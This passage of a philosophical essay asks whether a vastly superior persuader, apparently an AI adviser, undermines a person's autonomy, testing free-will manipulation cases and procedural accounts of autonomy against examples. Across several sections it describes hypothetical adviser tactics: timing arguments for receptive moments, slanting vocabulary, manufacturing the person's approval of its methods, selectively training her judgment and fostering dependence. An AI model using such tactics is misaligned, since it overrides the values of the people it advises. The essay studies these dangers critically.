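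A small calculation shows why this matters even if the total influence is the same. Suppose that a woman is choosing between two options, and that the side with more weight wins. Her own leaning has a weight of 1. Four outside influences also have a weight of 1 each, and each is equally likely to push either way, independently of the others. They split two against two in 6 of the 16 equally likely combinations, so her own leaning decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. If one persuader controls all four and always pushes them the same way, their combined weight is 4 and her leaning never decides the outcome.

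The calculation shows that the woman's own view matters in only one of the two cases, even though the amount of outside influence is the same in both. The embeddedness argument does not account for this difference. The calculation is a simplification, since people do not deliberate by weighing fixed quantities. Besides cancelling out, influences that disagree show a person that the question is open and give her arguments against each side.

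### Agents whom somebody designed

Philosophers of free will have spent decades on a closely related problem. They mainly ask about moral responsibility rather than autonomy, but responsibility also depends on whether an action is the agent's own. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Incompatibilists deny this, and one of their main arguments relies on the case of a person whom another agent has secretly set up to act as he does.

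Robert Kane called the general danger "covert nonconstraining control". A nonconstraining controller shapes what people want so that they willingly do what the controller intends, unlike a jailer, who holds prisoners against their will. The control is covert if the people don't know about it. Kane's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its adults can do whatever they choose, but its designers conditioned them as children to choose only what they can have. Frazier, one of the designers, boasts that the community is the freest place on earth.

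The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* credits Derk Pereboom with giving the argument its sharpest form. In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions compatibilists usually set for responsibility. In Case 1, neuroscientists control his thinking from moment to moment by stimulating his brain. In Case 2, they only programme him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In Case 3, his household and community train him to reason this way when he is too young to prevent it. In Case 4, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in Case 1, that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible, and that he is therefore not responsible in Case 4.

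Mele's zygote case removes the neuroscientists' interference. The goddess Diana knows the laws of a deterministic world and the position of everything in it. She assembles a zygote in a woman, choosing its atoms so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and performs it, and he may reason as well as anybody. If he isn't free, it is hard to see why a man with an ordinary conception and exactly the same life would be.

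These arguments assume that the designed agent is not free and that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary agent whose actions are determined by the past. A compatibilist can reject the first premise and accept that the designed agent may be free, which the philosopher Michael McKenna calls the "hard line". The "soft line" is to reject the second premise by finding a relevant difference between the two agents.

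The dispute about superior persuaders has the same structure. Relational theorists take a hard line if they say that persuasion by an AI is just more of the influence that formed us all. They reason that because ordinary people are autonomous, the person steered by the AI is too. Defenders of abstention need a soft line that lets them call the steered person unfree without implying that everyone else is unfree too.

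John Martin Fischer takes the hard line about Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks those distant intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. This is persuasive about parents, but much less so about someone who is still influencing a person when the decision comes, and Fischer himself treats that case differently. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer allows that Plum is responsible in Case 2, where the design is confined to the start of his life, but not in Case 1, where Plum doesn't own the process by which he decides. An adviser that talks to a woman every day influences her as she decides, as the neuroscientists influence Plum in Case 1, although it uses reasons rather than electrodes.

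Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that a soft line defeats Pereboom's argument. The manipulator's intention is an obvious candidate for the difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. In surveys by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, and by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo, people held an agent less responsible when a manipulator had intended the agent's act than when the manipulator had caused it without intending it. Pereboom replies by replacing the neuroscientists who manipulate Plum in his argument with a machine that comes into existence by chance and has the same effects on him. Nobody intends those effects, but Pereboom thinks Plum is still not responsible. If he is right, a mindless process can undermine a person's agency just as deliberate manipulation can. An intention might still matter because it keeps the process on course when circumstances change.

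People may also be reacting to the damage done to the victim. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), Chandra Sripada describes the standard story, in which a manipulator covertly shapes the victim's mental states so that the victim chooses what the manipulator prefers, apparently of his own volition. Sripada surveyed people's judgments about such a case and found that they had more to do with harm to the victim's psychological capacities than with his lack of ultimate control. This finding helps compatibilists, but its support for the abstention argument is mixed, since a persuader could leave someone's capacities intact and still get its way every time.

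In Mickelson's alternative diagnosis of the zygote case, Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires, and determinism has nothing to do with it. But the regress shows that nobody creates herself in that way. If this is why designed agents are unfree, then everybody is unfree, and Diana's plan makes Ernie no less free than he would otherwise be. A special objection to steering must therefore rest on something about the steering itself, beyond the fact that the person didn't create herself.

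### Finding the causal source

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a soft line that is precise enough to apply to persuaders. Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* sets it out and criticises it. The proposal builds on the interventionist theory of causation, on which one variable causes another if changing the first, without directly changing anything else, would change the second. An action usually has many causes in this sense, and Deery and Nahmias define its causal source as the prior variable with the most invariant relation to it.

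Suppose that X and W are both causes of an action, Y. The relation between X and Y is stronger than the relation between W and Y if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. With the background conditions held fixed, it predicts the value of Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other relation does under interventions on W.
2. It predicts the value of Y across a wider range of relevant changes to the background conditions.

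The causal source of Y is the cause with the strongest relation to it, though ties are possible. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person acts freely and is responsible for what she does only if the action's causal source lies in her own agency, meaning the psychological features compatibilists regard as sufficient for free will.

They apply this to a version of Mele's story. Danny finds a wallet with $500 in it, deliberates and keeps the money. Manny does exactly the same, but Diana designed him so that he would. Danny's decision is the source of his theft, because he would have carried it out in rain or snow and whether the wallet was black or brown. A police officer might have stopped him, but nothing earlier in his life predicts the theft so well across different circumstances. An officer might also have thwarted Manny's decision, but Diana would have foreseen the officer and designed Manny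 differently to get the same result. Her plan therefore predicts the theft in circumstances where his decision does not, which makes her the source of his theft. On this account, an aim can matter because someone who wants a particular result, and has the power to get it, will make up for obstacles that a blind cause would not, even if intentions have no special power of their own.

Diana is an extreme case. *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, a later paper by Deery and Nahmias, argues that determinism does not imply that perfect prediction is possible in any world with laws like ours. If so, no real being could do what Diana does. But a persuader doesn't need to. Diana has to get everything right thirty years in advance, whereas an adviser can see how someone responds to an argument and try another one the next day. Deery and Nahmias also discuss manipulators who stay "online" and step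 in again if things go wrong, and they think that their first condition then also counts in the manipulator's favour.

Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions, which they call "reliability" and "stability", can conflict. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the boss's enemy at dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to the killing, because it could have varied in many ways, such as the method and the day, and each variation would have changed the murder. The boss's decision is more stably related to it, because the assassin has a contract to fulfil and will go ahead despite a cold or a good film on television, and if she fails, the boss can hire somebody else. Deery and Nahmias give no rule for weighing one condition against the other.

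None of the obvious repairs works well. If a source must win on both conditions, neither killer is a source, so neither is responsible, which is absurd. If winning or tying on one is enough, both killers are sources, but so is Manny, and he no longer differs from Danny. If reliability takes priority, the boss is not responsible. If stability does, a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole may not be responsible, because the pothole might predict the crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction does. If sourcehood comes in degrees, Manny's decision is a source to the same degree as Danny's, whatever Diana's degree is. Her share would reduce his if the degrees had to add up to a fixed total, but that contradicts the common view that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together.

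These objections seriously weaken the account as a theory of blame. They matter less for its use here, because we can ask whether a decision depends more on a persuader's aim or on the person's values without assigning responsibility. But we do need to change what is compared. Deery and Nahmias compare Diana's plan with the output of Manny's psychology, which is his decision to keep the money. When a persuader succeeds, the person's final decision still produces her action in the normal way, but the persuader may have displaced the influence of the values she had before the conversation. We should therefore compare the persuader's aim with those earlier values.

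### A hundred decisions

Suppose a woman makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and her values favour one option before anybody advises her. In 50 decisions, an adviser promotes the option she already favours, and she chooses it. In the other 50, the adviser promotes the other option. A vastly superior persuader persuades her in 45 of those 50 decisions, and a friend of ordinary ability does so in 5.

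With the persuader, her decisions match the persuader's aim in 95 cases (50 + 45) and her own prior values in 55 (50 + 5). With the friend, they match the friend's aim in 55 cases and her prior values in 95. Someone trying to predict her decisions would therefore do better to ask the persuader in the first situation and to ask her in the second.

Interventions give the same result. Reversing the aim of a persuader that initially agrees with her raises the chance that she decides against her own values from 0% to 90%, whereas reversing the friend's aim would raise it only to 10%. If her values change instead and the aim stays the same, her decision changes with them only 10% of the time under the persuader, but 90% of the time with the friend. These figures illustrate the control version of the abstention argument. The embeddedness argument does not answer it, because the friend influences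 her too and she still governs herself.

But the 95 matches do not by themselves show that the adviser controls her. Suppose the adviser tries to follow the evidence. In the 50 cases of agreement, both picked the better option. In the 50 conflicts, the adviser is right 45 times and she is right 5 times. She is an excellent judge of arguments, so she changes her mind in exactly the 45 cases where she was wrong. Her decisions again match the adviser's aim 95 times and her prior values 55 times, but she seems to have governed herself very well.

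These situations would differ if somebody reset the adviser to argue for the worse option every time. The woman started with the right view in 55 of the 100 cases. If she is an excellent judge, she holds out in all 55. If the adviser instead wins nine conflicts in ten whatever the merits, which is the power Armstrong's condition is meant to detect, she holds out in only five or six. In the other 45 cases she started with the wrong view, and the reset adviser agrees with her. She then stays wrong even if she is an excellent judge, because nobody has told her what she was missing.

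So an adviser whose aim follows the evidence can be a highly invariant cause of what people do without ruling them. A fire alarm, for example, is a better predictor of whether people will leave a building than most facts about their characters, but they leave because they want to live and the alarm is good evidence of a fire. If it rang every day for no reason, they would soon ignore it. A count of matches can't show whether the woman responds to her adviser's reasons in the same way.

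An adviser might instead aim at whatever serves the woman's interests, but it then matters who judges what those interests are. If she has asked it to talk her out of buying things late at night, her own values set its aim. If she changed her mind about shopping, its aim would change, and so would her decisions. But if the adviser pursues its own view of what is good for her regardless of what she values, a change in her values doesn't change its aim. The figures are then 95 and 55, as in the original example, even if the adviser is kind.

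An adviser that follows her values can also shape them. It could make her want something in March and help her get it in April, and it would appear to have served her perfectly. The example therefore uses the values she had before the influence began. Those are fairly easy to identify over one conversation. After ten years with the same adviser, she may have few values left that predate it, and comparing its aim with hers becomes almost as hard as comparing a mother's aims with the values of a child she raised.

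### When ordinary shaping is aimed and concentrated

Contrasting diffuse culture with a single persuader makes culture look better than it is, because social shaping can also be aimed and concentrated. Plum's community in Pereboom's Case 3 trains him towards a particular character, and real communities do this too. A government that controls the schools, newspapers and broadcasters can make them all push the same way. In the earlier calculation, the four influences would then no longer be independent, and a citizen's own leaning would count for no more than it would against one persuader. If steering is objectionable because it is aimed and concentrated, such propaganda is objectionable for the same reason, whether or not any individual propagandist is especially gifted.

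Advertising is more complicated because advertisers compete, but their competition protects people only where the advertisers' interests differ. Cosmetics companies disagree about which cream a woman should buy, but they all gain if she worries about her skin. Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well, has many friends and regularly feels bad because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body, and the norm has become so familiar that she treats it as natural. Nobody chose this result for her in particular, and no single company could have produced it, but many feminists doubt that her desire for the right look is autonomous.

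The same entry describes Susan Wolf's JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up to share all his father's values. His upbringing was about as concentrated as an upbringing can be. Wolf thinks JoJo is unfree because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong, not because one person had so much influence over him. On her view, a wise and gentle father with as much power over his son might have raised a free man. This challenges the steering reply, because it makes the result of the shaping matter more than the number of people who did it. But a defender of abstention can answer that JoJo's father was shaping a child who had to get his values from someone, while the persuader's target already has her own.

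Diffuse influence can also undermine autonomy. Choi recalls a passage from *Anna Karenina* that Gerald Dworkin used, in which Stepan Arkadyevich reads a liberal newspaper and holds the majority's views on science, art and politics, though none of these subjects interests him. When the majority changes its views, his change too, without his noticing. His autonomy suffers because he never asks where his opinions came from or whether they are any good, even though nobody steers him and he could read other newspapers. Choi's own argument concerns countries that adopted liberal ideals under pressure from more powerful countries. A woman there may sincerely want an independent life, partly because foreign influence taught her to regard her own culture as backward. She then acquires the ideal of autonomy itself through an influence that looks much like manipulation, though she may still have good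 reasons to keep it.

An influence can come from one source or many, and in either case it may be aimed at a particular outcome or not. The more worrying kind is aimed and comes from one source. A vastly superior AI adviser comes close to this, but state propaganda already fits the description, and a loving but domineering parent nearly does. Social shaping therefore does differ from steering, but humans can steer people as well as machines can.

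So adding more voices is a good remedy only if they are independent. Schwitzgebel's proposal to bring other superintelligent systems into the conversation would help much less if developers had trained all of them on the same material to please the same kinds of users. A person also doesn't escape a single source just by refusing to consult it. A woman who distrusts a popular adviser and asks her sister instead may still get the adviser's opinion if her sister asked it first.

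## Accounts that test reflection and the history of a belief

Procedural accounts of autonomy start with what a person thinks of her own decisions. Counting how often those decisions match her adviser's aims leaves this out. We can apply four of these accounts to three variants of Rosa's decision to stay in paid work. In variant A, she decides after her adviser gives its reasons once. In variant B, she decides after it spends weeks choosing what to raise and when. In variant C, her decision comes out of a habit of consulting it before every serious decision.

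### Wholehearted identification

The simplest test looks only at how a person's desires fit together when she acts. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a cake. A higher-order desire is about other desires, such as wanting to be rid of the craving for cake. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, holds that a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. He calls such a person "wholehearted". If a desire she disowns moves her anyway, it has power over her but no authority. Frankfurt is writing about free will, but philosophers also treat his test as an account of autonomy.

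Passing a test of reflection needn't take much effort. Frankfurt thinks people identify by default with most of what they find in their minds, and that even weary resignation counts as acceptance. He also thinks a person needn't have produced her own motives. In his view, she need only take responsibility for her character now, however she came to have it. He disagrees with Aristotle, who held people responsible for their characters because their earlier actions had helped to form them.

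One might ask why a higher-order desire should represent what a person really wants, since she could question that desire too, and then the one above it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that Frankfurt later appealed to decisions in response. For example, someone who keeps checking a sum may eventually commit herself to an answer, and that commitment also covers any further checks she might make.

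Rosa passes in variant A if the thought of her pension moves her to stay in work and she is content to be moved by it. She passes in variant B on the same condition, because the weeks of careful timing are part of her history, which the test doesn't cover. She passes in variant C if she is happy to be someone who asks the adviser first. She fails only if she is torn, for example if money keeps her in work and she wishes it didn't. Oddly, this means that a persuader who gets Rosa to stay makes her less free if clumsy enough to leave her with misgivings, but not if skilled enough to remove them.

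### Endorsement and its threshold

Marilyn Friedman's test requires more depth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives, a person is autonomous under this test when she acts on wants that she has endorsed in self-reflection and that express what she really cares about. The reflection needn't be conscious, and it can involve emotions and imagination. Her commitments must matter to her. Lee gives the example of a person who doesn't care about being English, and whose typically English behaviour therefore doesn't autonomously express who she is.

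Friedman discusses a woman who stays with an abusive partner because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks coercion makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the woman's reflections show what she cares about. If staying expresses her deepest commitments, she has crossed the threshold for autonomy, though she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

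Friedman also restricts what may happen during the reflection. According to Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, a person must not be too much under "the controlling power of another person" while she reflects. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, says that manipulation and deception must not distort her reflection either.

Rosa passes in variant A if staying in work fits what she deeply cares about. In variant B, the answer depends on whether the adviser is controlling or manipulating her. Its truthfulness doesn't settle this, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* observes that even selecting information might be manipulative. Friedman can therefore object to variant B, but only with a separate account of control. In variant C, Rosa is above the threshold if relying on the adviser is part of how she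 wants to live. If she has come to believe that people like her should leave serious decisions to better judges, she has arguably accepted a norm that devalues autonomy, and Friedman would count her as less autonomous but still autonomous.

### Autonomy as a set of skills

Diana Meyers explains autonomy in terms of a person's skills rather than any single act of endorsement. The skills are those of self-discovery (finding out what one feels and wants), self-definition (settling what sort of person to be) and self-direction (living accordingly). On her view, the authentic self is the changing collection of traits that emerges as someone uses these skills, and a choice is autonomous if the person uses them well in making it.

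People can have some of these skills without the others. Meyers thinks Western girls are often brought up to be emotionally perceptive, which helps with self-discovery but may hinder self-definition and self-direction. She thinks the reverse is likely for boys. She also grants that a smoothly functioning, well-integrated self might need "drastic overhaul", so she can't rely on contentment as a sign of autonomy.

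Meyers's discussion of female genital cutting shows how influence can build the skills of autonomy. She describes education programmes that invite women to explore their feelings about sexuality, to empathise with the families of girls who died, or to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. The educators presumably hope to change the women's minds. Meyers still counts successful programmes as increasing autonomy, because the women use introspection and imagination to reach their conclusions.

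In variant A, Rosa passes if she uses the adviser's reasons as material for her own thinking. In variant B, it matters who does the thinking. Rosa exercises her imagination if the adviser asks her to picture an ordinary Tuesday at home with her father, but she doesn't have to if it simply tells her how she would feel. Meyers's account differs most from Frankfurt's in variant C. The adviser's good questions might make Rosa better at noticing her feelings while giving her less and less practice at deciding how much they should matter. She might show enough skill in each decision and still lose autonomy over the larger course of her life, which Meyers calls programmatic autonomy.

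### Personal history

John Christman's test concerns how a desire developed. In Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, the main example is a woman brought up to believe that women should be nothing but humble companions to their husbands. She then moves to a society full of opportunities for women and stays with her abusive husband. Nothing stops her from leaving except her own desires. Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing didn't let her reflect on her values in the light of reasonable alternatives. On his account, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

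1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
3. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to them.
4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational.

The inhibiting factors Christman mentions are things like drugs and emotional stress. Minimal rationality means having no manifest inconsistencies, so a person with false beliefs can still be minimally rational. The conditions apply to how the desire came about, not to what it is for. Someone who once hated the idea of loving a particular man can still love him autonomously, as long as she doesn't object to how she came to love him. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes a companion version of the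 test that also excludes self-deception.

Christman later replaced resistance with alienation and applied the test to a person's basic values and commitments. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the newer conditions. The person must be competent to act on the value and to reflect on it critically. The value is authentic if she wouldn't be alienated from it were she to reflect on it at length, in a variety of conditions and knowing its history. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The imagined reflection must also not be constrained by "reflection-distorting factors".

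Rosa again passes easily in variant A. In variant B, suppose the adviser mentioned her pension just after she had looked at her bank balance, because it predicted that she would be receptive. She fails if she would have resisted on learning this, and passes if she would not have minded. The test could therefore give different verdicts on two women whom the adviser treated identically, which seems reasonable, since some people would happily pay for a coach who worked this way. In variant C, the exception in the third condition matters. A smoker who decides with a clear head to hire a hypnotist may lose her craving autonomously, and Rosa might likewise have chosen with a clear head to let the adviser guide her. If the habit instead developed without her noticing, we have to ask how she would react to an accurate account of how it grew.

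### Why the size of the gap drops out

These four accounts seem to permit even a vastly superior persuader. They consider Rosa's desires, commitments, skills and history, but not the difference between her ability and the adviser's. Friedman's condition about controlling power comes closest to addressing that difference, but the adviser could have great skill without using it to control her. Relying on the adviser doesn't rule out autonomy either. Walsh says that a person may autonomously submit to someone else's direction, including that of an alleged expert, if she does so competently and the choice connects with her own values. This is a serious reply to the abstention argument because it explains how Rosa could learn from a far cleverer adviser and still govern herself.

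But these accounts may be better at detecting crude interference than skilled persuasion. Martin argues that proceduralists mostly notice threats that are external and coercive. She cites Christman's description of a woman who had no education, was punished for her curiosity about different lives, and was trained for a single role. A superior persuader could educate Rosa, welcome her questions and tell her about lives she had never considered, and still lead her to the conclusion it had chosen.

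### The hypnotist objection

The classic objection to tests like Frankfurt's is that a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire. Suppose a hypnotist works on Rosa overnight, and she wakes up wanting to stay in work and wanting to be moved by that desire, without any misgivings. She passes the test because she is wholehearted, but most people would still say that the hypnotist had made the decision.

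In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) adapts a case from Alfred Mele. Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys torturing animals, but leave her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him.

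Frankfurt accepts the consequence. In a passage that Cyr quotes, he says that a manipulator could give someone a new character and that she would be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Cyr defends this with the regress argument about self-creation. Nobody shapes the character she starts with, so Beth's lack of control over her new character can't by itself make her unfree.

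This is a consistent position on responsibility, but it doesn't answer the question about the persuader. Even if Beth governs herself after the operation, the psychologists didn't respect the woman she was the night before, who identified with her kindness and would have rejected the change. Likewise, the adviser might make Rosa wholehearted by overriding her earlier self, and a test applied only to the later Rosa can't detect this.

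### Benson's student

Christman's attention to history is meant to handle such cases, and it does better with the hypnotist, who never gave Rosa a chance to reflect on what he was doing. It has more trouble with influences that work slowly and in plain sight. Paul Benson describes a student who feels bad about lacking "the right look". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection, she has absorbed the norms of beauty so deeply that it isn't plausible that she resisted them, or would have resisted them even if she had been aware of what was happening. On Christman's test, her desire to spend so much time and money on her appearance could therefore count as her own.

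But the student would judge the process by standards it gave her. If somebody showed her a cosmetics company's marketing plans, she might reply that the company was only telling women what everybody knows, that looks matter. Her negative feelings don't show that she fails Christman's later version of the test, because they are about her looks. She isn't alienated from the norm just because she thinks she falls short of it. Quante also objects that, on the most charitable reading, only "deep" alienation rules out autonomy. The student could then have quite serious doubts about the norm and still pass.

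A proceduralist could reply that the student is autonomous. This reply has some force in her case, since she knows her own life better than philosophers do. It is less convincing when a single persuader has arranged for the person to approve of what it did.

### Manufactured endorsement

Suppose the adviser in variant B also tries to make Rosa approve of its methods. It tells her truthfully that it chooses its moments, points out that good teachers do the same, and reminds her how well its earlier advice worked out. When she thinks about how it persuaded her, she is grateful. Her endorsement is wholehearted, it fits what she now cares about, and she isn't alienated from its history.

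The rationality condition doesn't prevent this. Christman thought it practically impossible for an outsider to know a person's beliefs and desires well enough to judge them inconsistent. But an adviser that has talked to Rosa for years might know where hers conflict. If she wants both security and time with her father, it could help her resolve the conflict in favor of whichever suits its aim, and she would be equally consistent either way.

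The adviser could also supply the words Rosa uses to reflect on her choice. Martin draws on Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth's observation that a man will find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father if people use the phrase as a euphemism for unemployment. If the adviser always calls looking after Rosa's father "giving up work", Rosa may think very carefully about it but still in terms that already favour one side.

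Passing a test is informative only if people who lack autonomy fail it more often than people who have it. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 govern themselves and 50 are under a persuader's control. If 45 of the self-governing people and 15 of the others pass, 75% of those who pass govern themselves. If the persuader learns to make 45 of its 50 pass as well, the figure falls to 50%, the same as the share of self-governing people in the whole group. Frankfurt's account faces a different problem, because he thinks freedom consists in wholeheartedness, rather than treating wholeheartedness as evidence of freedom. If the persuader makes people wholehearted, they are free on his account, so the persuader's critics can't use his test to object to what it did.

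If developers reward an AI for advice that people later say they were glad to get, they are training it to produce something close to what Christman's second condition requires, whether or not they intend to.

### Asking the earlier Rosa

The best historical reply is to ask how Rosa would have reacted on the first day, before the persuasion began. She would be shown the whole plan, including the timing, and told whether the adviser could just as easily have talked her into leaving work. If she would have refused to go through with it, her later gratitude doesn't show that the adviser respected her. The adviser can't have shaped this reaction, because it wouldn't have started persuading her yet. Beth's psychologists also fail this test.

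People are sometimes rightly glad of influences they would have refused, such as a parent's insistence on piano practice. Christman's distinction between process and outcome partly answers this, because the earlier Rosa needs to accept only the method, not the conclusion. A bigger problem is that the reply works only if there was a time before the adviser. After ten years in variant C, the Rosa from before the adviser may be too distant to have a view about her present choices. Someone who grew up with the adviser never had an earlier standpoint. Christman assumes that his model applies to adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, an assumption he calls "highly artificial".

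Another way to repair the test is to count the adviser's influence as a distortion of Rosa's reflection. Gerald Dworkin's requirement of "procedural independence," as Lee describes it, excludes decisions that result from undue influence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) warns that an account is incomplete if it simply stipulates which influences pervert a person's reasoning. Adding "superior persuaders" to the list would assume what the abstention argument is meant to prove, but if they are left off, manufactured endorsement would still pass the test.

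A more principled addition would be to require that Rosa's conclusion respond to reasons, the same requirement that counted against Armstrong's any-belief persuader. This wouldn't require her to hold any particular values, but it would take the test beyond the internal consistency that Christman requires, because we would need to know how her thinking responds to reasons she might never have heard. We would also need to learn this without relying on the adviser's account of her.

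### Measuring the skills separately

Meyers's account suggests a different check, one that doesn't depend on Rosa's approval. We could ask her to make the best case for leaving work, or see whether she notices a bad argument for staying. A persuader that had worn down her judgment would have trouble hiding the damage from this test, so this reply deals with manufactured endorsement better than the historical one. It is especially useful in variant C, where the likely damage is a gradual loss of practice.

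The adviser could still train Rosa selectively. Suppose she learns to spot 9 out of 10 flawed arguments for leaving work but only 3 out of 10 for staying. She gets 12 out of 20, the same score as someone who spots 6 out of 10 on each side. The test would therefore have to compare her scores on the two sides as well as count the total.

A persuader might also leave Rosa's skills intact and win anyway. A club chess player who loses every game to a grandmaster hasn't become worse at chess and has probably improved. If Rosa's skills are better than ever but never change the outcome when she talks to the adviser, it is hard to see how she governs herself in those conversations. We could require her skills to be adequate for the persuader she is facing. The test would then account for the gap between her skills and the persuader's, but the same skills could be enough for Rosa to govern herself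 with her sister and not with the adviser. Her autonomy would depend partly on whom she was talking to, which goes beyond the causal role that Meyers gives to relationships.

### Degrees of autonomy

Many proceduralists would avoid an all-or-nothing verdict. Cyr says Beth meets the minimum for freedom but has less of it than an ordinary adult, because she has less control over what she is like. He compares her to a novice tennis player, who has less control over her serve than an expert. Rosa in variant B might similarly be autonomous, but less so than an ordinary adult. We could then criticise the adviser without denying Rosa the standing to make her own decisions.

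Whether the reply works depends on what the degrees measure. If they measure how deeply Rosa endorses her choice, a better persuader will give her a higher score. If they measure her control over how she became the person she is, as Cyr suggests, the adviser can't raise the score just by making her feel in control. Cyr thinks people gain this control over time by evaluating and reshaping the characters they started with. But if the adviser also guides her evaluation, years of apparent self-improvement may give her no more control than she had at the start.

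Walsh sets the threshold at the capacity to perceive options where they exist and connect them to one's own life, values or goals, and would assess a choice several times, including after it has been made. This could detect whether an adviser had kept Rosa from seeing an option such as part-time work. One could also check on her after six months without the adviser. If her conviction fades, the adviser was probably sustaining it. If it lasts, she may have made the decision her own, or the adviser may have persuaded her so thoroughly that the effect persists.

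Perhaps the problem lies in Rosa's relation to the adviser, and closer inspection of her reflection will never reveal it. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that "social autonomy", a form of freedom compatible with determinism, explains what goes wrong both in ordinary indoctrination and in fanciful cases of manipulation. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) discusses a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will affects a person's freedom. Pereboom's chance-made machine is a difficulty for those views, but they can at least explain why it might matter that the adviser arranged Rosa's endorsement, even when the endorsement looks exactly like one she reached alone.

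## Accounts that test self-trust and answerability

If a persuader convinced Rosa that her judgment isn't worth much but left her reasoning intact, tests of reflection could miss the harm. Some relational theorists hold that she would still have lost autonomy, because governing oneself requires some confidence in one's judgment.

Trudy Govier argues that people can rely on their own reflection only if they have a sense of their basic competence and worth, and can keep it when others criticise them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives, the victims of rape and incest she discusses tended to blame themselves afterwards and doubt their own judgment. Carolyn McLeod writes about patients such as Anna, who miscarries at six weeks and is in turmoil but gets little sympathy from the people around her. Women in her position often hear that it was a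 blessing in disguise, or that they could have lost a baby. Partly because nobody takes her grief seriously, Anna comes to feel incompetent even to say what she feels.

Govier's condition about criticism is more sensible if it requires a person to be able to keep her confidence against the critics she actually faces, rather than against any possible critic. If it covered every possible critic, perhaps nobody would be autonomous once a far superior persuader existed, even if it never spoke to them. On the narrower reading, Rosa's adviser could take away her self-trust by attacking it, but not just by being cleverer than she is.

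### The physician's wife

Paul Benson's 1994 example is closer to Rosa's situation. A woman is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, treats her personality as a medical problem and regards her as unstable and "hysterical". She becomes helpless and disoriented, and stops believing in her own worth. Her critical faculties still work. She concludes that she is incompetent from reasons that a respected scientific establishment accepts, and she doesn't resist the change in herself, because she trusts that establishment too. Benson holds that she has lost autonomy along with her sense of worth.

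The husband doesn't need to bully or trick her. She has reason to think he knows more about medicine than she does, and she revises her opinion of herself much as a sensible person might. An adviser that had been right about Rosa's pension, her tax and her father's illness would have earned at least as much trust. If it then told her, with examples, that she decides badly when anxious, Rosa would have good reason to believe it, and she might apply this to every decision she cares about.

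The husband's expertise harms the woman by making his low opinion of her so hard to reject. His superior knowledge alone would not do this, since another physician could use the same knowledge to assure her that passionate people aren't ill.

### When self-distrust is justified

Most readers will assume that the husband's diagnosis is wrong. McLeod's account is more useful when an unfavorable judgment of someone may be true. She describes self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity, and holds that autonomy requires justified self-trust. People can overestimate as well as underestimate themselves. If Rosa is hopeless with pensions but doesn't realize it, an adviser that proves it to her removes only unjustified confidence.

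But Rosa may judge her competence by how she does against the adviser, which can mislead her even if the adviser is scrupulously honest. Suppose she is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right about 63 and both are wrong about 3. They disagree about the other 34, and the adviser is right in 27 of those disagreements and Rosa in 7. People remember the disagreements, and if Rosa judges herself by them, she will think she is right about 20% of the time instead of 70%.

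By McLeod's standard, her self-distrust would then be unjustified, even though nobody had lied to her. The adviser could correct this distrust by pointing out how often she had reached the right answer herself, or it could leave her dependent on its advice just by saying nothing.

For Benson, a sense of worth means regarding oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct by standards that one thinks others might fairly apply. It doesn't require believing that one is usually right. Rosa can believe that the adviser is far better at forecasting her income and still think that she is the person to explain why she did or didn't look after her father. A superior persuader can therefore be fully open about its superiority without harming her in Benson's sense, as long as she doesn't infer that someone better qualified should do the explaining too.

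### Holding oneself answerable

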